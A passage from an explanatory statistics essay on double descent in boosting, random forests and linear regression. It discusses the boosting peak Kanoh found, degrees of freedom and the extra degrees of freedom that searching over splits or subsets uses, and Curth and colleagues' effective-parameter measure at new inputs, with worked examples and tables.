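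The predicted location of the peak is much less reliable than the prediction that a peak exists. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the features, the bound passes 1,000 between 45 and 54 candidates, whether a dataset has 3 features or 79. In the real data, the smallest eigenvalue reached its minimum an average of 24.6 candidates from the predicted location, and the peak in kernel ridge regression was an average of 21.0 away. These errors are almost half the predicted value.

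Kanoh traced the gap to two properties of real data. When features are correlated, different pairs of thresholds can divide the examples in almost the same way, so the rank grows more slowly than the bound. When a feature's values bunch together, some leaves are nearly empty. Shuffling each feature separately removes the correlations, and replacing a feature's values with their ranks spreads the values out.

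| Change to the inputs | Average distance of the lowest eigenvalue from the prediction | Average distance of the kernel ridge peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 21.0 |
| Each feature shuffled separately | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Values replaced by ranks | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.67 |

With both changes, the prediction is off by less than one candidate. Shuffling the features also destroys their relation to the labels, so this is a convincing test of the geometry but doesn't measure useful prediction. It also means an analyst cannot find the peak in an ordinary dataset by counting thresholds.

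### Boosting that follows the residuals

The kernel describes boosting with random trees, whereas real boosting chooses the tree that best fits the current residuals. Ustimenko and colleagues connect the two through a setting called random strength, the amount of noise added to the score of each possible split. When it is zero, the program always takes the best split. As it grows, the choice becomes closer to uniformly random. They proved that boosting approaches the kernel ridge solution with a large enough random strength, a small enough learning rate and enough rounds. They studied symmetric trees, which apply the same test to every branch at a given level, and left test error to future research.

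Their guarantee does not cover Kanoh's experiments. The bound on the squared distance between the boosted model and the kernel ridge solution contains a term proportional to the learning rate times the number of training examples. In the California runs that product is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, which is large compared with the label variance of 1. The close match between randomised CatBoost and kernel gradient descent is therefore an experimental finding. The support for a kernel description is weaker for default CatBoost, whose splits follow the residuals. Its peak appears in a similar place, but Kanoh does not claim that the fixed kernel describes its training.

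Greedy selection could matter because it leads to a different kind of solution. In the earlier example of a single observation with features (3, 4) and label 10, the minimum-norm coefficients are 1.2 and 1.6. Boosting with very small steps, with each feature as a possible building block, gives 0 and 2.5 instead, because the second feature always has the stronger relation to the residual and so every step goes to it. These coefficients have a larger sum of squares than the minimum-norm pair (6.25 against 4) but a smaller sum of absolute values (2.5 against 2.8).

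Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, studied this kind of boosting with a fixed collection of p building blocks. If run long enough, it reaches the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. When p is much larger than n and the building blocks are independent with equal variance, the test error from label noise shrinks in proportion to σ²n/p for the minimum-ℓ2-norm solution, but only in proportion to σ²/log(p/n) for boosting. Boosting does worse because it puts the noise on at most n building blocks instead of spreading it over all p. Ignoring constants, when p is 100 times n, the error from noise is 1% of σ² for the minimum-ℓ2-norm solution and about 22% for boosting. When p is 10,000 times n, the figures are 0.01% and 11%.

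If real boosting behaves this way, more thresholds should help it much less after the peak than they help the random-tree kernel. The theory covers only the side where p exceeds n, so it does not trace the whole double descent curve. Its precise rates assume normally distributed features and pure-noise labels, whereas path features equal 0 or 1 and overlap heavily. Kanoh's median fall of 0.462 for default CatBoost suggests that more thresholds still help a good deal, but that median mostly measures the descent from a high peak, and the slow rate applies much farther out. Su and colleagues also derived a stopping time from the noise level, without tuning. A model stopped at that time has the best possible rate of error on the training inputs, under a condition on how large the coefficients grow along the way.

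Another line of theory lets the trees depend on the residuals. Clément Dombry and Jean-Jil Duchamps showed that, as the learning rate shrinks to zero, boosting with suitably randomised trees follows a smooth path, the solution of a differential equation in a space of functions. The equation is nonlinear because the choice of trees changes with the residuals. *A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow* (2026) builds on this result and describes how the path fluctuates from one training sample to another around its large-sample limit. A theory of this kind could eventually explain the peak without assuming a fixed kernel.

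### What changes in the 2023 conclusion

Curth and colleagues wrote that the second descent appears "exactly (and *only*)" where one way of adding parameters gives way to another. They were describing the experimental evidence that existed in 2023, which for boosting was the 2019 curve. Kanoh's paper doesn't change their criticism of that curve, which switches from adding boosting rounds to averaging. But the broader inference that boosting has no double descent along a single axis no longer holds, because the error in Kanoh's experiments still peaks even though what is being added never changes.

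The peak fits Curth and colleagues' account of linear regression. Kernel ridge regression with a tiny penalty is almost a minimum-norm fit on path features. Until the rank of K reaches n, new thresholds give the model new directions to fit. After that, they can only change the basis, as the excess features did in the random Fourier experiment. So for the random-tree kernel, the number of fitted directions again doesn't increase during the second descent. Nobody has checked this for default boosting.

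So far, the result is also weak evidence about how boosting behaves in ordinary use. Most of the evidence comes from 1,000 training examples, trees of depth two, little regularisation and a million rounds. The main programs allow roughly 255 thresholds per feature by default. With eight features and depth two, the bound is then about 1.8 million directions, and deeper trees raise it much further. An analyst with a few thousand rows and default settings is already far past the peak, and would see it only by choosing a very coarse grid and training for much longer than usual. No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The most useful replication would vary the number of thresholds at commonly used depths and numbers of rounds, with and without early stopping.

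## When does a model use more or fewer parameters than it contains?

A boosted model in Kanoh's experiments stores four million leaf values, and a minimum-norm fit on 20,000 features stores 20,000 coefficients, but in both cases the training labels determine far fewer numbers. Each method needed a separate argument to show this. Statisticians have a more general measure, degrees of freedom, which measures how closely a model's fitted values follow the training labels, regardless of what the model stores.

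### How closely the fit follows the labels

Keep the n training inputs fixed and redraw only the noise in their labels, which has variance σ². Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value at training input i, meaning the model's prediction there. The degrees of freedom are

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their own averages. It is zero if the fitted value does not depend on the label, and σ² if the fitted value equals the label. A model that always predicts 7 has zero degrees of freedom, and a model that reproduces all n labels has n. The statistician Bradley Efron introduced this definition of degrees of freedom in 1986, and Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, interprets it as the effective number of parameters a procedure uses.

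The definition has a direct use. If μᵢ is the true value at input i, the expected squared error on the training label is

σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)² − 2Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

A fresh label at the same input has the same expected error without the last term, because the fit has never seen its noise. Averaging over all n inputs gives

test error at the training inputs − training error = (2σ²/n) × df

The left side is the optimism, the amount by which training error understates prediction error. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, each degree of freedom adds 0.02 to it. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) points out that the identity needs no assumptions about the fitting procedure.

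For a linear smoother, a method whose fitted values are weighted sums of the labels with weights that do not depend on the labels, the covariance is easy to work out. Let Sᵢⱼ be the weight of label j in fitted value i. The labels' noise is uncorrelated, so only the label's own weight matters, and Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) = Sᵢᵢσ². The degrees of freedom are therefore S₁₁ + S₂₂ + … + Sₙₙ, the trace of the weight matrix. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, run through several cases:

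- Predicting the mean of all labels gives each label a weight of 1/n, so the trace is 1.
- In k-nearest-neighbour regression every training example is its own nearest neighbour and has weight 1/k, so the trace is n/k. With 100 examples, that is 20 at k = 5 and 100 at k = 1.
- In a tree, an example in a leaf of ten has weight 1/10 in its own fitted value, so the weights in each leaf add up to 1 and the trace is the number of leaves.

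The result for trees gives the degrees of freedom only if the splits were chosen without looking at the labels. For ordinary least squares, S = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Moving the first matrix in a product to the end doesn't change the trace, so S has the same trace as (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, which is the p × p identity matrix and has trace p. Least squares on p linearly independent features therefore has exactly p degrees of freedom, the same as its raw parameter count.

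### Penalties and small steps

Ridge regression keeps a fraction γ²/(γ² + λ) of the least-squares fit along a direction with singular value γ, so

df = Σᵣ γᵣ²/(γᵣ² + λ)

Ten orthonormal features (perpendicular columns of length one) have ten singular values of 1. With λ = 1, each direction counts as half a degree of freedom, so the model uses 5 degrees of freedom although it has ten nonzero coefficients. With λ = 9, it uses 1. The penalties that removed the double descent peak can be much larger. In the earlier worked example with 100 observations, the best penalty for a model with 100 features was 940. By the standard large-sample formula for singular values, that model uses about 9 degrees of freedom, compared with 100 without the penalty.

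Boosting spends its parameters gradually. Suppose that every round applies the same linear smoother to the residuals, and that this smoother reproduces a fraction s of some pattern in the labels. As in the kernel account of boosting, each round removes the same fraction of what is left, so after m rounds the fit contains 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ of the pattern. Adding up these fractions over all the patterns gives the trace of the combined smoother:

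df after m rounds = Σᵣ (1 − (1 − sᵣ)ᵐ)

A pattern with s = 0.5 contributes 0.5 degrees of freedom after one round of boosting, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu used this count for L2-boosting. Ten such patterns contribute 5, 7.5 and 8.75 degrees of freedom after the same rounds, and the total never exceeds 10, however many coefficients the program stores. The splits in boosted trees normally depend on the residuals, so the formula leaves out some of their degrees of freedom.

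The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, in *On the “degrees of freedom” of the lasso*, proved that the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of its degrees of freedom, whatever the features. A lasso fit that keeps 12 of 500 features has therefore used about 12 parameters. The lasso uses the labels to choose those 12 features, but this doesn't add to the count, whereas for other methods such a choice uses extra parameters.

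### The price of a search

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 training examples whose labels were pure noise, grew a regression tree on them, and repeated this with new labels to estimate the covariance at each example. No pattern existed to be found. The averages over ten such simulations were:

| Leaves | Degrees of freedom with 1 feature | With 5 features | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
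| 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 48.5 |

A tree with two leaves stores two averages. But with ten features, the program has 990 places to put the split, and it picks the one that best separates labels that happen to be high from those that happen to be low. The fitted values then follow the noise far more closely than they would with a split fixed in advance. Jianming Ye found much the same for trees in 1998.

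Using a parameter count to choose a model can lead to the wrong choice. When labels are pure noise with mean zero, leaf averages remove a fraction df/n of the variance from the training error. The tree with 16 leaves and ten features therefore has a training error of about 0.52σ², and its test error at the same inputs is about 1.48σ². An analyst who estimates test error by adding 2σ²/n to the training error for each leaf would get 0.52σ² + 0.32σ² = 0.84σ² for the tree, compared with 1.01σ² for predicting the mean. The analyst would choose the tree even though the features don't predict the labels.

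Spuck and Berger (2026), in *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom in tree-structured varying coefficient models*, encountered this problem in a kind of linear regression that uses small trees to let each coefficient change with the values of other features. With ten features and five splits, the model has 16 free parameters, but on noise labels it used 49.9 degrees of freedom with 100 observations and 60.0 with 1,000. They fitted a formula to simulated values like these and used it in the Bayesian information criterion, a common score that penalizes a model for each parameter. This selected models more accurately than using the free-parameter count, and the selected models predicted better.

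Some methods already add degrees of freedom to account for the search, but the number they add is a guess. Multivariate adaptive regression splines build a surface out of bent straight lines, and the usual software adds two or three degrees of freedom for every bend. Wang and colleagues found that this adjustment did not match the simulated covariance for any number of features they tried. Calibrating it by simulation gave better predictions on an artificial problem with 200 observations, especially when there were many features.

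Choosing features for a linear regression also uses degrees of freedom. Best subset selection tries all the subsets of a given size and keeps the one with the lowest training error. Ye showed that when the features are orthonormal and the labels are pure noise, a subset of size k chosen from p features uses degrees of freedom equal to the expected sum of the k largest of p squared standard normal variables. Picking the best one of ten features therefore uses about 3.8 degrees of freedom for one coefficient. In a simulation by Tibshirani with 20 observations and ten correlated features, subsets with slightly fewer than three features on average used about nine degrees of freedom.

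Subset selection and the lasso are easiest to compare when every feature affects just one label, so that each fitted value depends only on its own label. Suppose 100 labels are pure noise with σ = 1, and both methods keep the labels larger than 1 in absolute value and set the other fitted values to zero. Each method then keeps 31.7 labels on average. Subset selection reproduces a kept label exactly, but the lasso moves it towards zero by 1, so a label of 1.5 becomes 0.5. By Tibshirani's formulas, the lasso uses 31.7 degrees of freedom and subset selection uses about 80.

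The difference comes from how the fitted values change at the cutoff. By a theorem of Charles Stein, if the noise is normal and the fit changes smoothly with the labels, the degrees of freedom equal the expected sum of the slopes. Each slope is the rate at which a fitted value changes with its own label. In both methods the slope is 1 for a kept label and 0 for the rest, so the expected sum is 31.7. But under subset selection, when a label rises from 0.99 to 1.01, its fitted value jumps from 0 to 1.01, and these jumps add another 48 degrees of freedom. The lasso has no jumps, so its total stays at 31.7. In Tibshirani's account, the lasso's shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by its search.

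Choosing a tree's splits or a subset of variables adds no degrees of freedom beyond the parameter count when there is no choice left to make. A tree with a separate leaf for each of the n examples copies all the labels, so it has n leaves and n degrees of freedom. The leaf count therefore roughly matches the degrees of freedom at both ends of the first half of the 2019 forest curve, where a single tree grows, but is much too low in between.

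### What averaging does to a forest

The covariance between a label and an average of predictions is the average of each prediction's covariance with that label. So if all the trees in a forest come from the same random procedure, the forest has exactly as many degrees of freedom as one of its trees. Averaging can still reduce test error at the training inputs, because it lowers the training error without changing the gap between the two.

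Bootstrapping reduces a forest's degrees of freedom. A fully grown tree copies the labels in its own resample, and the labels left out don't affect it. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Randomization as Regularization*, note that a resample omits 36.8% of the examples on average. A forest of such trees on 10,000 examples with distinct labels therefore has about 6,300 degrees of freedom, compared with 10,000 for one fully grown tree trained on all of them. This is probably why *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles* (2020) reports that, on a problem with two features, several bagged trees (trees trained on bootstrap resamples) together had fewer degrees of freedom than a single tree.

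Trying fewer features at each split shortens the search. Mentch and Zhou simulated data from three linear formulas and a curved one, limited the number of leaves per tree, and let each split choose from 10%, 33%, 67% or all of the features. At every leaf limit, the degrees of freedom rose with the share of features tried, but the forests always used more degrees of freedom than the maximum number of leaves per tree.

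Mentch and Zhou conclude that the random choice of features acts like a penalty. The analogy is exact in one simple case, where we average many least-squares fits, each using a random half of ten orthonormal features. Each feature appears in half the fits, so averaging halves its coefficient. Ridge regression with λ = 1 does the same, and both use 5 degrees of freedom. A penalty should help most when labels are noisy. In Mentch and Zhou's simulations, forests that tried a third of the features at each split beat forests that tried all of them when noise was high, and the lead shrank and eventually reversed as the signal got stronger.

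But the penalty may not be the whole explanation. *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) examines patterns that forests can pick up and plain averages of bootstrapped trees miss, which a penalty would not normally make possible.

### When the count falls as the model grows

"Effective number of parameters" suggests a number that rises with the size of the model and stays at or below the number of labels. Neither has to be true. Consider two labels, each with a true value of 10 and noise variance 1, and a model that may keep either label or both and must predict zero for the rest. With one coefficient, least squares keeps the larger label. The degrees of freedom are then almost exactly 1 + 10/√π, or 6.6, on a dataset that contains only two numbers. (Errors in the table are sums over the two labels.)

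| Coefficients | Degrees of freedom | Training error | Test error at the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 202 | 202 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 89.7 | 103.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The middle model has the most degrees of freedom because a tiny difference in noise decides which fitted value is about 10 and which is 0. Each fitted value is large exactly when the noise in its label is high, so the covariance between them is large. If the true values were 100, the model would have 57 degrees of freedom, and this number grows without limit as the true values increase.

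Tibshirani's subset selection shows the same effect in a less artificial example. With 100 labels and ten strong features, choosing about five of them adds more than 30 degrees of freedom beyond those for the coefficients, because many sets of five are almost equally good. Choosing all ten adds almost none, because the same ten are selected every time. The total therefore falls from over 35 to about 10 as the model doubles in size. When all 100 features are strong, a model with 50 of them has well over 300 degrees of freedom. Tibshirani cites two 2013 papers, by Janson and colleagues and by Kaufman and Rosset, that found similar reversals. An obvious objection is that such a number cannot measure complexity and that it is misleading to call it a parameter count.

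The reversals also weaken two of the results for trees. The first is Spuck and Berger's, who simulated noise labels partly because Ye had argued that these give the highest count. That may hold for trees, where Ye found only small differences between datasets, but in Tibshirani's example a strong signal quadruples the count for subset selection. The second is that forests' degrees of freedom rise with the number of features tried. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (Chen, Klusowski and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in forward selection, which adds one feature at a time and always takes the one that lowers training error most. Like a forest, their version considers only a random subset of the features at each step and averages over many runs. For orthonormal features, they proved that the degrees of freedom never fall as the subset gets larger, provided that those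 of ordinary forward selection rise by less and less with each step. Without that condition, the count can go up and down, and an intermediate subset can have a higher count than a full search. Ten strong features among many irrelevant ones would probably break the condition, since the count in that case drops and then climbs again.

The objection does not affect the link between degrees of freedom and optimism. In the table, the model with one coefficient has 6.6 degrees of freedom, and the gap between its test and training error is 13.3, or about 2 × 6.6. Using the raw count of one would give a gap of 2. Degrees of freedom therefore show how far to trust the training error, even when they are useless for ranking models by size.

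They also remain a sensible measure of size for many of the methods in the double descent debate. For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the formula gives a count that cannot exceed the number of features or of observations and that falls steadily as the penalty grows. The lasso's count has the same limits if no features are exactly redundant. Problems arise with fits that jump when a label changes slightly, including trees. They can also arise when the analyst uses the labels to choose the settings. For example, picking the best λ on the same data is a small search that the ridge formula omits.

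Degrees of freedom can't distinguish between models that fit their training labels exactly, which is a more serious limitation for studying double descent. Every such model has n degrees of freedom, because each fitted value is the label itself. The minimum-norm fit has 10,000 at both the peak of the 2019 regression curve and the far end of its second descent, and a forest of interpolating trees has 10,000 whether it contains two trees or a thousand. Those models make identical predictions at the training inputs but very different ones elsewhere, so Curth and colleagues and Patil and colleagues measure complexity at new inputs instead.

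## Do the curves become U-shaped when complexity is measured at new inputs?

Curth and colleagues start from a property that all the methods in the dispute share: every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. At an input x, the prediction is

f(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + w₂(x)y₂ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ

Statisticians call a method of this kind a smoother. The weights depend on x and can be computed for new inputs as well as training inputs, so two models that make identical predictions on the training data can have different weights at new inputs.

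### The weights of each method

In k-nearest-neighbour regression, the k training examples closest to x each have a weight of 1/k, and all the others have a weight of zero. A tree works similarly, but its leaves determine which examples are neighbours. If the leaf that contains x holds m training examples, each has a weight of 1/m. When every leaf of a fully grown tree holds a single example, each prediction equals one training label.

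A forest averages the predictions of its trees, so its weight on each training example is the average of the trees' weights on that example. Suppose we pass a new input to four fully grown trees. It lands in the leaf of training example 17 in two of them, example 42 in another, and example 80 in the last. The forest's weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on these three examples, and zero on the rest.

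Boosting takes more work, because each tree fits residuals instead of labels. A new round adds ε, the learning rate, times the average residual in the leaf that contains x. That average residual is the leaf's average label minus its average current prediction. The average label is a weighted sum of the labels, with the ordinary tree weights, which we can call a(x). Each current prediction is a weighted sum of the labels too, with the weights from the previous round, and so is their average. The weights after round t + 1 therefore follow from the weights after round t:

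new w(x) = old w(x) + ε × [a(x) − average of old w(xᵢ) over the training examples in x's leaf]

The earlier boosting example had inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, labels 0, 2, 10 and 8, and a learning rate of 0.85. All weights start at zero. In the first tree, a new input at 4.5 shares a leaf with the last two examples, so its weights become 0.85 × (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), or (0, 0, 0.425, 0.425). In the second tree, it shares a leaf with the last three examples, whose old weights average about (0.14, 0.14, 0.28, 0.28). Adding 0.85 times the difference between (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and that average to the input's old weights gives new weights of about (−0.12, 0.16, 0.47, 0.47). Multiplying these by the labels and summing gives 8.74, the same prediction as before. One weight is negative and the weights sum to 0.98, neither of which can happen in a single tree or a forest.

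For linear regression, we get the weights by putting the formulas for the coefficients b into the prediction xᵀb:

w(x)ᵀ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ for p < n

w(x)ᵀ = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ for p ≥ n

These weights can be negative and large. In the earlier example with two nearly identical training inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the weights at the new input (1, 0) are 11 and −10. With labels 2 and 2.3, the prediction is 22 − 23 = −1. If we add a third feature, with values 1 and −1 at the two training inputs, the weights at (1, 0, 0) are only 0.25 and 0.23.

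### Counting parameters at a new input

The measure that Curth and colleagues propose is based on the squares of these weights:

effective parameters at new inputs = n × average over new inputs x of [w₁(x)² + … + wₙ(x)²]

The squares come from the variance of a prediction, which is σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) if the weights do not depend on the labels and the noise in the labels is independent with variance σ². In ordinary least squares with p features, this variance averages pσ²/n over the training inputs, so n times the average sum of squares is p. Statisticians had long used this quantity at the training inputs as one way of counting parameters, and Curth and colleagues extended it to averages over any set of inputs. According to Patil and colleagues, Luan and colleagues had proposed a related measure for linear smoothers in 2021.

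The covariance definition of degrees of freedom does not extend easily to new inputs, because a new input has no training label of its own.

For k nearest neighbours, the k weights of 1/k have squares that sum to 1/k, so the measure is n/k, the same as the degrees of freedom. A single fully grown tree on 100 examples behaves like k = 1 and uses 100 effective parameters. The four trees with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 use 100 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 37.5, although they have 400 leaves in total.

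When the weights are never negative and add up to one, as in all these examples, the measure lies between 1, when the prediction is the mean of all labels, and n, when it copies a single label. Dividing n by the measure gives an effective number of neighbours, which is about 2.7 for the four trees.

A short calculation shows what happens as a forest grows. Suppose that two randomly built full-size trees give the same neighbour to a new input with probability P. In a forest of B such trees, the expected measure is

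n × [P + (1 − P)/B]

With n = 100 and P = 0.1, the expected measure is 100 for one tree, 32.5 for four and 10.9 for a hundred. Its formula has the same form as the earlier one for the variance of a forest, with P in place of the correlation between trees. Adding trees never raises the expected measure, and making the trees more random lowers its limit because they agree on a neighbour less often.

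Regression weights need not add up to one, so the measure has no upper limit for linear regression. In the example with two training inputs, it is 2 × (11² + 10²) = 442 at the new input (1, 0). Adding the third feature lowers it to about 0.23, even though the raw parameter count rises from two to three. Both models fit the two labels exactly.

### Why error cannot fall twice at the training inputs

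At the training inputs, neither measures of this kind nor test error can separate the two models. Suppose a model fits every label exactly and we test it on fresh labels at the same inputs. At input i it predicts the training label, μᵢ + eᵢ, where μᵢ is the true value and eᵢ is the noise. The fresh label is μᵢ + eᵢ′, where eᵢ′ is independent noise. The prediction is off by eᵢ′ − eᵢ, so the expected squared error is 2σ² for any such model.

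This calculation uses only the fact that the model interpolates. At fixed inputs, a minimum-norm fit therefore has the same expected error on 20,000 features as on 10,000, and a forest of a thousand interpolating trees has the same expected error as one such tree. Error at these inputs cannot fall a second time once training error reaches zero. Curth and colleagues prove this for any loss function, since all interpolating models make identical predictions at the training inputs.

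Curth showed the contrast with a linear regression on 100 training examples. Only 50 features affected the labels, the noise had standard deviation σ = 1/2, and Curth kept adding irrelevant features. The error at new inputs showed double descent. The error at the training inputs followed a U-shaped curve until there were 100 features, then stayed flat at an expected value of 2σ² = 0.5.

The weights of an interpolating linear smoother are equally uninformative at the training inputs. They do not depend on the labels, and the smoother must return yᵢ at input i for any set of labels, so the weight on yᵢ is one and every other weight is zero. The squared weights sum to 1 at every training input, and the effective parameter count, which is n times the average of these sums, is n. Every minimum-norm fit past the threshold in the 2019 experiment therefore uses 10,000 effective parameters at the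 training inputs.

A tree's leaves depend on the labels, so this proof does not cover trees. When many examples share a label, a tree can fit them all with a few large leaves. Each example has a small weight, so the measure at the training inputs stays well below n. If all the labels are different, each example needs its own leaf and the measure is n again.

Much of the early theory behind the U-shaped curve assumed fixed inputs, which suited agricultural experiments, among others. Curth thinks this assumption delayed the discovery of double descent at least as much as the shortage of large unregularised models did. Fixed inputs still arise in practice, for instance when a continuous measurement is recorded only as "high" or "low", so that people with different values share the same input. Curth warns that fitting noise remains a danger in such cases.

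### Folding the 2019 curves

Curth and colleagues computed the measure for the 2019 experiments on 10,000 MNIST images. Each digit had its own model with its own weights, so they reported the measure for the model that separates zeros from the other digits. For trees, boosting and regression, the measure at new inputs rose along the first part of the composite axis, where the model gained leaves, boosting rounds or principal components. It fell after the switch to adding trees, boosted models or excess features.

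For the forest and the averaged boosted models, averaging causes the fall. The sum of squares of an average of weight vectors cannot exceed the average of their sums of squares, and it is smaller whenever the vectors differ. For regression, the fall depends on the features. In the earlier example, an excess feature that was 100 times larger at the new input than in training raised the squared weight there from 0.92 to about 23, so the measure can rise after the switch. It did not rise with random Fourier features on images.

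They then plotted test error against complexity measured at new inputs instead of the raw parameter count, and the double descent shape disappeared for all three methods. Models from the first half of the composite axis still formed a U, with the highest measured complexity at its right end. Across the second half, measured complexity fell, so the curve turned back to the left, and test error fell too.

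Curth and colleagues held the number of trees, averaged models or excess features fixed and varied only the number of leaves, boosting rounds or components, respectively. Each fixed value gave a separate convex curve of test error against effective parameters. With more trees or more excess features, the curve moved down and to the left, and its right arm became less steep. The same pattern appeared on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The double descent curve therefore becomes a family of curves, and two models with the same number of effective parameters can have different test errors.

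The boosting peak that Kanoh found involves no switch, but that curve may well become U-shaped too when complexity is measured at new inputs. If the kernel account is right, the weights at new inputs should be largest where the smallest eigenvalue is lowest, which is also where test error peaks.

### Is the measure just variance?

A simple case shows what the new horizontal axis contains. Take linear regression with independent, standard normal features. The expected sum of squared weights at a new input is the fraction next to the 1 in the earlier formula for test error. Multiplying it by n gives the effective parameters at new inputs:

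n × p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

n²/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

With 100 observations and 50 features, the first formula gives 102. With 98 features it gives 9,800, which is hard to interpret as a parameter count for a model with 98 coefficients. The measure matches the raw count only at the training inputs. New inputs can extend far along directions that the training inputs barely cover, where predictions are more variable.

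The mismatch does not depend on the features being normally distributed. Patil and colleagues give a result showing that the measure is close to p/(1 − p/n) in large samples for a broad class of features, correlated or not, as long as p is below n. With 50 features and 100 observations, that is 100. Their own measure uses a different scale, on which least squares with p features counts as p at new inputs too.

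We can now fold the exact curve from the earlier worked example with 100 observations and 1,000 equally relevant features.

| Features in the model | Effective parameters at new inputs | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.0 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 28.6 |
| 50 | 102 | 50.0 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 261 |
| 98 | 9,800 | 2,331 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 282 |
| 200 | 101 | 44.7 |
| 500 | 25.1 | 26.9 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 23.6 |

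If we plot the error in the last column against the effective parameters in the middle column, the peak near 100 features disappears because the worst models are now at the far right. As we add features beyond 100, the points move back to the left along nearly the same path. The result is not a U, since this example had no first descent. The points don't form a single curve either, because the models with 10 and 1,000 features both use about 11 effective parameters but have errors of 28.6 and 23.6. The weights determine how much of the noise reaches the predictions, but not how much noise there is, and the 990 features omitted from the small model act as additional noise.

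This leads to an obvious objection. When the weights do not depend on the labels, the expected test error at new inputs is

σ² + squared bias + σ² × (effective parameters)/n

The last term is the variance, so the measure is the variance in other units. Patil and colleagues make the related point that it measures "variance alone" and leaves out bias. A peak caused by variance must disappear when error is plotted against variance, because the model with the highest variance is always at the right-hand end. If the bias falls at first and then levels off, the plot is U-shaped. On this view, the folded curves only show the already accepted fact that error is the sum of bias, variance and noise.

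The best reply is that the measure can be useful without being independent of variance. Computing it requires no test labels, true function or noise estimate, so it was not guaranteed to put the fitted models in a sensible order. Several other measures don't, including the Rademacher estimates and the degrees of freedom when they are applied to forests. Curth and colleagues point out that a Bayesian parameter count, based on the curvature of the training loss, reaches n at the regression peak and stays at n afterwards.

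The measure gives another reason to doubt that complexity grows during the second descent. In the table, label noise affects predictions at new inputs less for the model with 1,000 features than for the model with 50, even though the larger model has a higher raw parameter count.

The reply also covers data without noise. When σ² = 0, the variance term is zero for any weights, so the horizontal axis cannot be variance. Even then, test error at new inputs in Curth's nearest-neighbour simulation was U-shaped in k, and therefore in n/k. Curth separates two ways in which the number of neighbours also affects bias. The average of the neighbours' inputs may not match the new input, and averaging the values of a curved function is not the same as taking its value at the average input.

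For example, let the true function be x², with a new input at 2 and training inputs at 1 and 3.2. The nearest neighbour predicts 1 instead of 4, an error of 3 that comes entirely from the mismatch in inputs. Averaging both neighbours gives (1 + 10.24)/2 = 5.62, an error of 1.62. Their average input is 2.1, where the function equals 4.41, so the mismatch accounts for 0.41 of that error and the curvature for 1.21. With more neighbours, curvature usually adds more error, and eventually the total error rises again. In Curth's simulations, the mismatch was by far the larger part of the bias.

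A U-shaped curve is therefore a finding about how bias changes with smoothing, and it does not follow merely from adding bias and variance. This defence is convincing for nearest neighbours and somewhat convincing for forests. It is weaker for regression, where folding the curve mainly confirms that the peak is a peak in variance, which was already clear from the singular values. The table also shows that the folded curve need not be a U.

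### Weights that depend on the labels

The link between squared weights and variance is exact only if the weights don't depend on the labels. Trees and boosting use the labels to choose their splits, so redrawing the noise changes both the labels and the weights that multiply them. Curth and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use the measure to describe the amount of smoothing, not to estimate variance.

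In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, the same three researchers checked how much this matters. They simulated 500 training examples with five features, held the inputs fixed, redrew the labels 20 times and refitted a range of forests each time. The actual variance of the predictions at new inputs was much larger than σ² times the sum of squared weights. Among forests whose trees had the same depth, however, the sum of squares still ranked the forests correctly by variance.

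They then changed how the forests were built to find the source of the gap. In one version they chose the splits using shuffled labels, so the splits did not depend on the real labels, and filled the leaves with averages of the real labels. This widened the gap. In another version they built the trees this way once and kept the same trees for every redraw of the labels, and the formula then predicted the variance very well. Most of the missing variance therefore comes from the trees changing between fits. Using the real labels to choose splits partly offsets this, because it makes some trees much more likely than others.

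For trees, then, the measure leaves out much of the variance, so it is not simply variance in other units. This weakens the objection, but it is also a shortcoming of the measure. Suppose that new inputs fall into a tree's leaves in the same proportions as the training examples. A leaf with m of the n training examples then receives a fraction m/n of the new inputs, and the tree uses n/m effective parameters for each of them, so every leaf contributes exactly 1 to the average. A tree with 16 leaves therefore uses 16 effective parameters at new inputs, whether its splits were chosen at random or by searching through ten features for the best ones.

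In the pure-noise simulations by Wang and colleagues, the tree that searched ten features had 48.5 degrees of freedom. The measure at new inputs leaves out the degrees of freedom added by searching. This matters little when comparing forests that differ only in the number of trees, because each tree does the same kind of search. It could mislead anyone who compares a tree with a method that does not search, such as regression on a fixed list of features.

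### What the measure adds to the explanation of forests

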